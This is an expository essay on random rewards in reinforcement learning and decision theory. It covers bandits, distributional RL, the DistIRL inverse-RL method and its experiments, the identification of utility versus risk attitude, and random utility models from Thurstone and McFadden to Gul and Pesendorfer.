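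Augmentation therefore adds states, which require more computation, without changing the best policy. According to Rawat and Rust, one round of the simplest method for solving Bellman's equation takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With 3 states, 3 actions and 4 reward values, that is 27 operations for the original process, 675 for the augmented process with 15 states and 36,963 for the version with 111 states. A program could avoid most of the extra work, but only by using the fact that the recorded draw makes no difference.

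The proof requires r(s, a) to be the mean reward given everything the agent knows. This condition fails if someone replaces the machine's coin every Sunday with one of unknown bias, because Monday's payment is then evidence about Tuesday's, and the state "ready" doesn't include that evidence.

### Draws as evidence

A learner is always in this position. The standard example is a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers whose average payments the player has to discover. Suppose the left lever always pays 0.5 coins. The right lever pays 1 coin with probability θ and otherwise nothing, where θ is either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The player has two pulls and wants the highest expected total.

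Pulling left twice gives 1. If the player starts with the right arm, they win half of the time. By Bayes' rule, a win raises the probability that θ = 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the next pull of the right arm is worth 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.68 and the player should stay. After a loss the right arm is worth only 0.32, so the player should switch to the left. The expected total is

0.5 + ½·0.68 + ½·0.5 = 1.09

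Without the noise, the right arm gives a reward of exactly θ every time, so the first pull reveals whether the arm is good. The expected total rises to 0.5 + ½·0.8 + ½·0.5 = 1.15. With the noise, a good arm loses on its first pull one time in five, and the player abandons it. If the modeler also averages over θ, the right arm always gives a reward of 0.5, so the two arms are identical and there is no reason to explore. Both simplifications remove the difficulty that the player faces.

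The same difficulty shapes the algorithms. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected return from each action and moves it part of the way toward each new result. If we treat every morning at the lever machine as a separate problem, the rule is

Q(pull) ← Q(pull) + α(R − Q(pull))

where R is the payment and α the step size. If the machine always paid 5, one pull with α = 1 would settle the estimate. With payments of 0 and 10, a constant α of 0.1 leaves the estimate fluctuating around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.15, although pulling is better than declining by only 1. Setting α = 1/n on the n-th pull turns the estimate into a running average, which needs 100 pulls to bring the standard deviation down to 0.5.

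Rawat and Rust give the general conditions for convergence. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Their version of the rule has a fixed reward and a random next state, but a random reward needs the same averaging. Trying every action infinitely often conflicts with always taking the action that looks best. A common compromise is to choose at random with a small probability ε, which keeps the agent's behavior slightly suboptimal as long as ε is above zero.

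### What a fixed utility does to the learning problem

All of this is compatible with a fixed utility function. Let w contain θ and the result of every pull, and let U(x, w) be the total payment from a course of action x. U is fixed, but the player still has to choose without seeing all of w. Each pull reveals one more part of w, and the player's beliefs, best policy and expected total of 1.09 are the same as before.

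*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that w combines here. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, as the player's uncertainty about θ does. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the agent knows the model perfectly, such as uncertainty about the next pull of an arm known to have θ = 0.8. Rigter also describes the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose state includes the agent's current beliefs about the environment. In the bandit, the relevant belief is the probability that the right arm is good, which the player can calculate from the recorded draws. So for a learner the record does change the best policy, even if the goal is only expected return.

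The mean-replacement result applies again in this larger process. The reward from the first pull of the right arm enters the calculation of 1.09 only as its mean, 0.5. But the draw also changes the player's belief to 0.8 or 0.2, and the model must still include that change.

The draw both determines the payment and provides evidence about θ, but these two roles can be separated. Suppose the right arm puts exactly θ coins into a sealed box, which the player opens after the last pull, and a lamp lights with probability θ at each pull. The payment is now a fixed function of θ and the action, but the player should still stay if the lamp lights and switch if it doesn't, and again expects 1.09. The bandit is therefore a good argument against deleting noise from what the agent observes, but the random reward's only advantage here over a fixed function of a recorded draw is that it is often shorter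 to write down.

### Learning the distribution of returns

Mean replacement also depends on expected return being the right goal. The reward hypothesis, a working assumption of the field, holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. Abel and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that a reward function requires preferences to be complete, although some values may be incomparable, and that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives. They cite the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate independence.

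The second claim is too broad. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its total winnings dislikes risk but still satisfies independence. Other risk-sensitive objectives do violate it, such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages the worst outcomes up to a chosen share of the probability. At a level of 5%, declining the lever scores 4 and pulling it scores 0, because the worst 5% of pulls all pay nothing. Mixing each option, at even odds, with a certain payment of 0 gives both a score of 0. The preference for declining then disappears, although independence requires it to remain.

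Rigter gives a medical reason for goals other than maximizing expected value. An aggressive treatment may work best for most patients but harm a minority, and a patient may reasonably prefer a milder treatment with a slightly worse typical result. Maximizing expected value is still a natural goal for someone who cares only about the total, such as the owner of a thousand lever machines.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return. Its basic equation replaces Bellman's equality between averages with an equality between distributions. Write Z(s, a) for the random return after action a in state s. For a fixed policy,

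Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′)

where R is the random reward and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. For a player who always pulls the lever, this gives a mean m = 5 + 0.9m, so m = 50, and a variance v = 25 + 0.81v, so v ≈ 132 and the standard deviation is about 11.5. If every pull paid 5, the mean would be the same and the variance would be zero. In practice, many programs store the distribution as a list of quantiles, the values below which given shares of the returns fall.

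An agent that learns the distribution of returns need not use all of it to choose actions. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard distributional methods still usually maximize the average, and that early ones were valuable because they made learning more stable and reduced the number of samples needed. Risk-sensitive extensions use the rest of the distribution. If we treat the return from pulling forever as roughly normal, its CVaR at 5% is about 26, while declining forever gives exactly 40. An agent that maximizes CVaR at that level therefore declines, although pulling has the higher mean.

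### Inferring a random reward from demonstrations

Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior. Most such methods estimate a single number r(s, a) for each state and action. Wu and colleagues argue that demonstrations may come from an expert whose rewards are random. For example, a robot that handles soft or fragile objects can get different results from the same movement because contact is unpredictable. In animals, the dopamine signals that help shape behavior vary from trial to trial. Their method, DistIRL, is designed to recover a reward distribution for each state and action from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations.

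The mean-replacement result implies that an expert who maximizes expected return behaves the same way under all reward distributions with the same means, so no number of demonstrations from such an expert is enough to infer the spread of the rewards. The method therefore needs an expert who cares about risk, and its policy-learning step must include an assumed attitude to risk.

Earlier methods look for a reward under which the expert's average return is at least as high as the learner's. DistIRL requires a stronger relation between the two returns, first-order stochastic dominance. One random amount X dominates another, Y, if for every threshold z, X is no more likely than Y to be at or below z. Equivalently, everyone who prefers more to less would find X at least as good as Y, regardless of their attitude to risk.

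Neither option at the lever machine dominates the other, since pulling is more likely to yield 0 and also more likely to yield 10. The size of an option's failure to dominate the other is the area between their cumulative distributions where its own is higher. Pulling fails to dominate declining by ½·4 = 2, because the probability of getting no more than any given amount between 0 and 4 is ½ for pulling and 0 for declining. Declining fails to dominate pulling by ½·6 = 3. The two areas differ by 1, as do the means.

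Write F_E and F_π for the cumulative distributions of the expert's and the learner's returns under a candidate reward. The objective is

max over π, min over r: ∫ [F_E(z) − F_π(z)]₊ dz + H(π) + ψ(r)

where [x]₊ is x if positive and 0 otherwise, H(π) is a bonus for varied behavior, and ψ(r) is a penalty on the reward. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. *Reward.* It adjusts the reward distributions to reduce the area in which the expert fails to dominate the learner. To estimate that area, it simulates returns for both, sorts them and compares the quantiles. The penalty keeps the reward distributions close to a prior, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
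2. *Policy.* It looks for a policy that does well under the current reward. Maximizing the area of violation directly is intractable, so the algorithm maximizes a risk measure of the learner's return, plus the bonus for varied behavior. Unless they state otherwise, Wu and colleagues use CVaR at 5%.

The replacement in the second step weakens the requirement. If X dominates Y, then X scores at least as high as Y on CVaR and on every other measure in the same family, each of which weights the quantiles differently. Dominance can be inferred from these scores only if X scores at least as high on all of them, and the algorithm checks only one.

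The reward step also has an uninformative solution. If every action in every state draws its reward from the prior, the expert and the learner have the same distribution of returns, so there is no violation and no penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations to approach, with precision ε, a point where small changes to the reward stop helping. They do not prove that it approaches the expert's reward, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

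### The experiments

The first experiment uses a 5×5 grid with goals in two corners. One goal gives a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other gives a more reliable reward. Wu and colleagues trained a risk-averse agent and recorded ten runs, nine of which ended at the reliable goal. DistIRL located both goals from these runs and assigned a high variance to the risky one. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the comparison method, recovered the means reasonably well but overestimated the reward in a third corner and failed to recover the variance.

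The second experiment uses recordings of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. An earlier study had divided their behavior into short units, such as grooming or sniffing, and measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region of the brain. Wu and colleagues treated the current unit as the state and the next unit as the action, with ten of each, and analyzed 159 sequences. They inferred rewards from the behavior alone, and the mean inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with mean dopamine. A version of DistIRL with skewed reward distributions did best, and its distributions were also closer to the measured ones than the Bayesian method's were.

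A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variance, so this is modest support. Wu and colleagues chose the skewed family because neuroscientists already knew that dopamine signals are skewed, so the match in shape is partly due to prior knowledge. They also describe many of the measured distributions as having several peaks, which the skewed family cannot reproduce.

The third set of experiments uses simulated robots that are occasionally penalized for dangerous movement. For example, when HalfCheetah, a running robot, exceeds a speed limit, it loses 70 points with probability 0.1. The average loss is 7 points, so an agent that maximizes expected return would treat the penalty like a fixed loss of 7. Wu and colleagues trained experts to maximize CVaR and gave each method ten demonstrations. The table shows average scores over five runs, with standard deviations. Behavior cloning copies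 the expert's actions without inferring a reward, while ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL are earlier methods built around expected return.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 ± 59 | 886 ± 1 | 1,526 ± 148 |
| Behavior cloning | 2,828 ± 281 | 346 ± 1 | 1,321 ± 26 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 ± 78 | 260 ± 10 | 798 ± 311 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 ± 231 | 192 ± 56 | 240 ± 50 |
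| Expert | 3,540 ± 44 | 892 ± 3 | 1,478 ± 200 |

DistIRL comes close to the expert on all three robots. The HalfCheetah figure is slightly uncertain, because the paper's supplementary experiments report 3,540 ± 44 for what appear to be the same settings, and that is also the expert's score in the main comparison. Offline ML-IRL was at a particular disadvantage because it relied on a model of the robot's movements trained on data from risk-neutral behavior.

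In a separate test with deterministic rewards, DistIRL scored 7,779 on HalfCheetah against 11,231 for Offline ML-IRL, which used additional data. With the same data, DistIRL scored 11,239. It was slightly ahead on the other two robots, so allowing for random rewards did little harm when the rewards were deterministic.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, on a version of HalfCheetah with skewed random rewards, and rescaled the scores so that the best variant got 1 and the worst 0. The full method scored 1.00. Replacing dominance with matching average returns lowered the score to 0.22, so most of the benefit came from the dominance objective. Also making the reward deterministic lowered it to 0.00. They did not report a variant with dominance and a deterministic reward, although its returns would still vary because of chance in the policy and the transitions. The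 experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the full method's success depends on random rewards.

### Random rewards or an uncertain observer

The learned distribution could describe randomness in the expert's reward or the observer's uncertainty about a fixed reward. The two are easy to confuse for a single step, but they give different distributions of total reward over several steps. Suppose a lever always pays the same amount, and an observer thinks that amount is equally likely to be 10 or 0. For the observer, two pulls pay a total of 0 or 20, with a variance of 100. If a separate fair coin flip decides whether each pull pays 10 or 0, the total can also be 10, and the variance is 50.

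Wu and colleagues say they are modeling the first kind of distribution, randomness in the reward, and contrast it with Bayesian methods that represent uncertainty about the parameters of a deterministic reward. When they simulate returns, they draw a new reward at every step, as in the coin example. But they derive the reward step from Bayes' rule. They start with a prior over rewards, treat small violations of dominance as more likely than large ones, and use the learned distribution to approximate the posterior, which is what an observer should believe after seeing the demonstrations.

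In general, one distribution cannot represent both uncertainty about a fixed reward and the variation in a random one. As informative data accumulate, a posterior over a fixed reward should narrow, whereas the distribution of a random reward should settle at its true spread. A full Bayesian treatment would have two layers, a distribution of rewards for each state and action and a posterior over what that distribution is.

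Because the simulations use new draws at every step, DistIRL is best understood as a model of random rewards, with a penalty for departing from the prior. Some of the learned variance may still reflect a lack of data. Where the demonstrations provide little information, the penalty pulls the learned distribution toward the prior, and a standard normal prior has a variance of 1 whether or not the reward varies.

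Varying the amount of data would help answer the question. Wu and colleagues trained the method on ten, five, three and one demonstrations, but reported the scores, not the learned variances. The scores held up fairly well. With a single demonstration, HalfCheetah still reached 3,238, while Hopper fell to 749 and Walker2d to 1,152.

### Reward spread and attitude to risk

Even an observer with unlimited data on some choices may be unable to separate the spread of a reward from the agent's attitude to it. Suppose an agent is indifferent between pulling an arm and receiving 0.25 for certain, and the arm pays either 1 or 0. One explanation is that the agent's utility is the amount itself and the arm pays 1 a quarter of the time:

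¼·1 + ¾·0 = 0.25

Another is that the agent's utility is the square root of the amount and the arm pays 1 half of the time:

½·√1 + ½·√0 = 0.5 = √0.25

On the scale where u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the agent's indifference implies only that u(0.25) equals the probability that the arm pays. Any probability between 0 and 1 fits, with a suitable utility function. Repeating the choice or offering other certain amounts would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the agent takes anything above 0.25 and refuses anything below it.

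Other data do separate the two:

| Observation | Linear utility, arm pays ¼ of the time | Square-root utility, arm pays ½ of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in 100 pulls | about 25 | about 50 |
| Known chance of 1 that is as good as a certain 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| Certain amount as good as the total from two pulls | 0.50 | 0.73 |

An observer can learn how often the arm pays by watching the payments, but that settles the matter only if the agent believes the same odds. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behavior, makes the general point that payoffs can be inferred from choices only under assumptions about information and the environment. It adds that if the model leaves something out, the inferred reward may partly reflect the agent's beliefs.

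The second test is better because it works for any increasing utility function and measures the agent's own view of the arm. As in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction, the known odds at which the agent is indifferent equal u(0.25), so they also equal the probability the agent assigns to the arm paying.

The third test does not need a lottery with known odds, but it requires more assumptions, including that the pulls are independent and that the agent cares about the total. To distinguish these two explanations, an observer would also have to assume a family of utility functions, such as powers of the amount, because if the function could have any shape, u(2) would be another unknown.

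In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) model an expert with a reward function r, which describes the task, and a separate increasing utility function U of the total reward, which describes the expert's attitude to risk. The expert maximizes E[U(Σ r)]. They distinguish three problems, which are learning U when r is known, learning r when U is known, and learning both, which they call the most interesting and challenging case. They solve the first. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the second, usually with a linear U. Even in that case, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behavior determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state.

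Knowing the reward is not enough to identify the expert's utility function U if the observer sees the expert in only one environment. Lazzati and Metelli construct cases in which two utility functions both fit the expert's behavior but recommend entirely different policies once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Observing the expert in more environments helps for the same reason that varying the odds of a lottery does. They prove that the optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards would determine U uniquely if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. No one could collect all that data, but the proof shows that the ambiguity comes from limited variation and not from the model itself. The proof also assumes that the expert has the same U in every environment.

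They also asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would act in a five-step problem with money as the reward. Ten said they would act differently depending on how much they had already won, which a risk-neutral agent would have no reason to do. The sample is too small and unusual to support strong conclusions about people in general, but the answers suggest that assuming a linear U can be a mistake even in simple problems.

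DistIRL tries to learn random rewards with the attitude to risk fixed in advance. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR at 5% is μ − 2.06σ. A single draw from the grid's risky goal, with μ = 1 and σ = 1, therefore scores the same as a certain reward of −1.06. An observer who assumed risk neutrality would conclude from the nine runs to the other corner that the risky goal was simply worse.

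An observer who assumes the right risk measure can use longer runs to separate the mean from the spread, if the draws are independent. The total of four draws from the risky distribution has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so its CVaR is −0.13, while four certain rewards of −1.06 have a CVaR of −4.25. This works only if the agent applies CVaR to the total. In their convergence analysis, Wu and colleagues use a nested version, which applies the risk measure at each step and adds up the results. Four risky draws then also score −4.25. A fixed reward of μ − 2.06σ always leads such an agent to the same behavior as the random one, so an observer can never infer the spread from demonstrations. The algorithm in the experiments avoids this problem because it applies CVaR to simulated returns.

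The choice of risk measure also strongly affects performance. In the supplementary experiments, the method scored 3,540 on HalfCheetah with CVaR at 5%, which matched the expert's attitude. It scored 2,851 with CVaR at 90%, which is close to risk-neutral, and only 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates a moderate mismatch, and the score of 3,384 with CVaR at 50% supports this. But they knew how the expert in these experiments had been trained, and nobody can look up the right risk measure for mice or people.

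Wu and colleagues describe their result as a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations, given the prior, the family of distributions and the dominance objective. They do not claim to recover a unique true reward, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

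## The case for utilities that vary from one choice to the next

People who face the same options twice often choose differently. In *Stochastic Choice Theory*, Strzalecki (2025) reports that people reverse a substantial share of their choices, whether the two trials are minutes or days apart. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) call this variation a robust finding. A fixed utility function over the listed options predicts the same choice every time, unless the person is indifferent, makes a mistake, or responds to something the list leaves out. Random utility models instead let the function vary between occasions, as it does for the lever player who is bold on some mornings and cautious on others.

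The idea began in psychology, where Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a stimulus, such as a weight in the hand, produces an impression that varies from trial to trial, and that people call one weight heavier when its impression is stronger on that trial. In 1960 Henry Block and Jacob Marschak replaced impressions with utilities and asked which choice frequencies a distribution over preference orderings could produce. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden turned the idea into a statistical method for analyzing choices such as whether to travel by car or bus. His utilities combine measured features, such as fare and travel time, with a random term for everything the analyst has not measured.

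As in the lever example, the probability of choosing a from a menu D is the share μ of utility functions that rank a top (again leaving ties aside):

P(a, D) = μ{u : u(a) ≥ u(b) for every b in D}

For example, suppose a café's customers have three orderings:

| Share | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 40% | coffee, tea, water |
| 30% | tea, water, coffee |
| 30% | water, coffee, tea |

From the full menu, 40% choose coffee, 30% tea and 30% water. If the tea runs out, everyone who would have chosen it takes water, so the shares become 40% coffee and 60% water. A few orderings therefore predict the shares for every smaller menu.

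*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes two readings of such a distribution. It can describe one person whose preference varies with a state that nobody else observes, or a population of people with different preferences. On the population reading, each customer at a café may have a fixed utility function, and the only randomness is in which customer comes in next. A café owner who sees anonymous receipts can't tell which reading is correct, but may not need to know in order to decide how much tea to buy.

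### Extreme-value shocks and the logit formula

McFadden's version splits the utility of each option into a fixed part and a shock, U(a) = v(a) + ε(a). The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution. The probability that a shock is at most x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)), where σ is the scale of the noise.

Take σ = 1 first. Option a wins with utility x if U(a) equals x and every other option falls below x. The density of U(a) at x is exp(v(a) − x)·exp(−exp(v(a) − x)), and another option b falls below x with probability exp(−exp(v(b) − x)). Multiplying these together and adding up over all x gives

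P(a) = ∫ exp(v(a))·exp(−x)·exp(−S·exp(−x)) dx, where S = Σ_b exp(v(b))

The substitution t = exp(−x) turns this into an easy integral from 0 to infinity:

P(a) = exp(v(a)) ∫ exp(−S·t) dt = exp(v(a)) / S

This is the logit formula. If two options have fixed parts of 1 and 0, the first is chosen with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. Only the difference between the fixed parts matters, so the same split applies to the lever machine if the fixed parts are 5 for pulling and 4 for declining. The player pulls on about 73 mornings in a hundred, and on the other 27 the shocks make declining the better option.

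For other values of σ the formula becomes

P(a) = exp(v(a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(v(b)/σ)

Fixed parts of 2 and 0 with σ = 2 again give 73 to 27. So do 10 and 0 with σ = 10. Taking logarithms shows why:

log [P(a)/P(b)] = (v(a) − v(b))/σ

The data determine only the right-hand side, so an observer can infer the utility difference divided by the noise scale, but not the difference itself. An observer who finds one group choosing 73 to 27 and another 88 to 12 cannot conclude that the second group cares twice as much, because it may care equally and have shocks half as large.

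Ratios avoid this problem because σ cancels. Suppose each extra dollar of fare lowers a commuter's log odds of taking the bus by 0.5, and each extra minute lowers them by 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 0.5 shows that a minute is worth 20 cents to the commuter, whatever the value of σ. An observer can also fix the scale by assuming that the player's v equals the number of coins. Raising the certain payment by one coin then changes the log odds by 1/σ, so the observer can calculate σ, the size of the noise in coins.

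The formula is simple because it rests on a strong assumption, that the shocks are independent. Suppose the owner installs a second, identical lever. Logit gives each lever a probability of e/(2e + 1) ≈ 0.42, so the player now pulls one of them on 84% of mornings rather than 73%. But whatever makes the player cautious on a given morning should count against both levers equally, so the second lever should change nothing. Modelers can let the shocks be correlated, or draw them from a multivariate normal distribution, but then they usually lose the closed formula. Rawat and Rust present the extreme-value assumption largely as a tradeoff of this kind, restrictive but much easier to compute with.

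### Rust's unobserved state variable

John Rust, who co-wrote that survey, extended McFadden's model in 1987 to people who plan ahead. He applied it to the maintenance superintendent of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Waiting saved the cost of a new engine but risked a breakdown, and the risk grew with mileage.

A Markov decision process with one reward function runs into trouble with such data. If mileage is the whole state, there is generally a single best action at each mileage. Two buses with the same mileage and different treatment then have probability zero under the model, and one such pair is enough to rule out every possible reward function. Rust's solution was to enlarge the state to (s, ε), where s is what the observer sees and ε is a list of shocks, one for each action, that only the agent sees. The reward becomes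 r(s, a) + ε(a). With independent Gumbel shocks that average zero, the solution has three parts:

V(s, ε) = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + ε(a)]

V̄(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V̄(s′)

In the first line, the agent knows the shocks and takes the best action. The second line gives the average of V before the shocks are known, which has this short form only because the shocks are Gumbel. The third line gives the value of an action without its current shock, including the value of the later choices it leads to. The probability of an action, as the observer sees it, follows the logit formula with Q in place of v.

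For one morning at the lever machine with σ = 1, V̄ is log(e⁵ + e⁴) ≈ 5.31. A player who always pulled would average 5. The extra 0.31 comes from declining on the mornings when that is better. Suppose the player must decide today whether to rent the machine for tomorrow or receive the 4 coins then. With γ = 0.9, the rental is worth 0.9·(5.31 − 4) ≈ 1.18 coins today, against 0.9 for a player with no shocks. The agent in this model thus anticipates that its tastes may change, and the player rents partly because they can decide whether to pull after learning tomorrow's mood.

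Rust's model is formally already a case of state augmentation, because the draw ε is recorded in a variable that the agent observes before acting. Given this full state, choice is deterministic, and r(s, a) + ε(a) is a fixed function of the full state and the action. Harsanyi's types work the same way. The mathematics does not require ε to represent taste. For the superintendent, it could be a rattle that he heard but the data omitted, and for the lever player it could be boldness. Further evidence is needed to tell whether ε reflects a hidden fact, a change of taste or an error.

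The model also needs an assumption about how shocks change over time. Rust let the next shock depend on the next observed state but not on the current shock. This assumption, called conditional independence, rules out unobserved conditions that persist, such as a player's week of boldness or an engine rattle that lasts from March into April. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience. Some estimation methods allow persistent shocks, including Bayesian simulations that treat the shocks as additional unknowns, but many remain burdensome.

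### Softmax policies in inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning derives the same formula, which it calls softmax, without shocks. The agent instead receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to σ times the entropy of its policy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a). Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it picks all actions equally often. The bonus keeps a learning agent trying every action, which Q-learning requires to converge.

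At the lever machine, an agent that pulls with probability 0.73 averages 4.73 coins and has an entropy of 0.58. Coins and entropy total 5.31, the same as for the player with shocks, and no other policy scores higher. The totals match exactly because, under an optimal choice, the average shock of the chosen action equals σ times the entropy. The taste for randomness in one model is therefore equal to the benefit of seeing the shocks in the other. Kang (2026) proves the general equivalence in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the two models have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution over recorded states and actions. A nonzero mean shifts every Q by the same constant and leaves behavior unchanged.

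We therefore can't distinguish the two models from records of states and actions, even though they describe different agents. Rawat and Rust doubt that the entropy bonus is psychologically plausible, since it isn't clear why people would care how random their own policy is. They mention a third derivation, by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which a person first decides how much to learn about the options, and learning reduces their utility according to an entropy measure. The choice probabilities again have the softmax form, but that model covers only a single decision.

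The two fields can use each other's methods because their formulas agree. Rawat and Rust's largest example of inverse reinforcement learning is a model of route preferences for Google Maps. It has 360 million parameters and uses 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. For recommending routes, it hardly matters whether a driver who takes the slower road has an unseen reason or just likes variety.

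### When choice frequencies fit more than one distribution

So far the shocks have had a known form. An observer who makes no such assumption has to recover the distribution of orderings from the choice frequencies alone. With three options and no ties, this works. Someone who picks b from {b, c} but not from {a, b, c} must rank a first, b second and c third. Therefore

share with ordering abc = P(b, {b, c}) − P(b, {a, b, c})

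and the same subtraction gives the other five shares. At the café, tea gets 70% against water and 30% from the full menu, and the difference is the 40% who rank coffee, tea, water. The formula also provides a test. If adding an option to the menu ever made another option more popular, the subtraction would give a negative share, and no distribution of orderings could produce the data.

Four options have 24 possible orderings, so there are 23 independent population shares to find. The menus supply only 17 independent frequencies: one from each of the six pairs, two from each of the four triples and three from the full menu. Different populations can therefore produce the same choice frequencies in every menu. In a standard example, half of one population has the ordering abcd and half has badc, while half of the other has abdc and half has bacd.

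| Menu contains | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| both a and b | a 50%, b 50% | a 50%, b 50% |
| only one of a and b | that one 100% | that one 100% |
| neither, so only c and d | c 50%, d 50% | c 50%, d 50% |

The rows cover every menu with at least two options, so the two populations cannot be told apart by their choice frequencies, even though they share no ordering. Any mixture of the two also fits these frequencies.

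The populations differ in which preferences occur together. Everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d in the first population, but d to c in the second. If a café ran out of both a and b, half of its customers would switch to c in either population, but only in the first would they be the customers who used to order a.

Asking each person to choose from both {a, b} and {c, d} would reveal the link directly. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) notes more generally that data on joint choices across menus can improve identification, and that a few menus may be enough if the preferences are suitably restricted. This approach is straightforward when the orderings belong to different people and don't change. If they are one person's moods, both choices have to be made in the same mood, and the observer can't see when the mood changes.

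### What choices between lotteries recover

Lotteries solve the problem without joint data, provided that every utility function in the distribution obeys expected utility theory. Suppose that everyone in the two populations assigns utilities of 4, 3, 1 and 0 to their first, second, third and fourth options. Offer them a choice between two lotteries:

- L gives a or c with probability ½ each.
- M gives a and b with probability 0.3 each, and c and d with probability 0.2 each.

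M is worth 2.3 to everybody, because it treats a and b alike and c and d alike. L is worth 2.5 to someone with the ordering abcd, 1.5 to someone with badc, and 2 to anyone with abdc or bacd. So half of the first population chooses L, and nobody in the second does. L is worth most to people who prefer both a to b and c to d, so the choice between L and M reveals a correlation between those preferences that choices from ordinary menus don't.

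Gul and Pesendorfer developed the general theory in *Random Expected Utility* (2006). Their random utility function is a probability measure over von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, and choice frequencies for every finite menu of lotteries uniquely determine the distribution of preferences. Lin gives a short proof for money prizes. Suppose the prizes are 0, 4 and 10 coins, with u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1, so that only u(4) is unknown. A person prefers a machine that pays 10 with probability p to 4 certain coins exactly when u(4) is below p. The share of people who choose the machine therefore equals the share with u(4) below p, and varying p from 0 to 1 gives the whole distribution of u(4). For the player who is bold on half of mornings, with u(4) = 0.4, and cautious on the rest, with u(4) = 0.6, the share of pulls jumps from 0 to ½ at p = 0.4 and from ½ to 1 at p = 0.6.

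With a fourth prize of 7 coins, the observer needs the joint distribution of two unknowns, u(4) and u(7). Lin's proof compares one lottery with slight variations of it, each of which shifts some probability between prizes. The frequency with which a variation is chosen shows how often a weighted sum r₁u(4) + r₂u(7) falls below some threshold. With suitable shifts, the observer learns the distribution of every such sum. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, only one joint distribution fits all of these.

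The theory also says when a random expected utility model is possible at all. According to the theorem in *Random Expected Utility*, choice frequencies come from such a model if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

- *Monotonicity.* Adding a lottery to the menu never makes another lottery more likely to be chosen.
- *Linearity.* Mixing every lottery in the menu with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the frequencies unchanged. If the player pulls half of the time, they should still do so when an extra toss decides whether they get their chosen option or nothing.
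- *Extremeness.* Nobody chooses a lottery that is merely a mixture of others on the menu. A player who can pull, decline, or let a coin decide between the two will never pick the coin, because one of the pure options is better in each mood.
- *Mixture continuity.* Frequencies change smoothly when the proportions of a mixture of menus change.

Linearity is the independence axiom applied to frequencies, so it has the same difficulties. In the example, with the extra toss, the choice is between a ¼ chance of 10 coins and a ½ chance of 4. Many people shift toward the larger prize in such problems, which is one form of the Allais paradox.

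In the supplement to *Random Expected Utility*, Gul and Pesendorfer show by counterexample that each condition is needed. Half the time, one rule picks the lottery with the lowest chance of a particular prize, and it divides the other half among the remaining lotteries according to the gaps between them. This rule satisfies every condition except extremeness, because it sometimes picks lotteries in the middle of the menu. The supplement also compares the theorem with an earlier one by Jean-Claude Falmagne, which covers a finite list of options without lotteries. Falmagne's conditions include monotonicity, but they also require differences between differences of frequencies to have the right sign, which Gul and Pesendorfer find hard to interpret as a statement about behavior. By contrast, experimenters have tested linearity many times.

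A single fixed utility function fits into the theory as the case where all the probability falls on one function. If u(4) is exactly 0.5, however, the player is indifferent at p = 0.5, and the model gives no prediction for that menu until the modeler adds a rule for breaking ties. Gul and Pesendorfer break ties with a second, randomly drawn utility function, and prove that the resulting behavior also fits a random utility that never ties. For a player who tosses a coin when indifferent, that random utility puts half of its probability on values of u(4) just below 0.5 and half on values just above, all within any positive distance of 0.5, however small. Such a distribution violates countable additivity, one of the usual rules of probability, so it is more of a mathematical device than an alternative explanation of the player's behavior. But even unlimited data on these choices would not distinguish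 it from a fixed utility.

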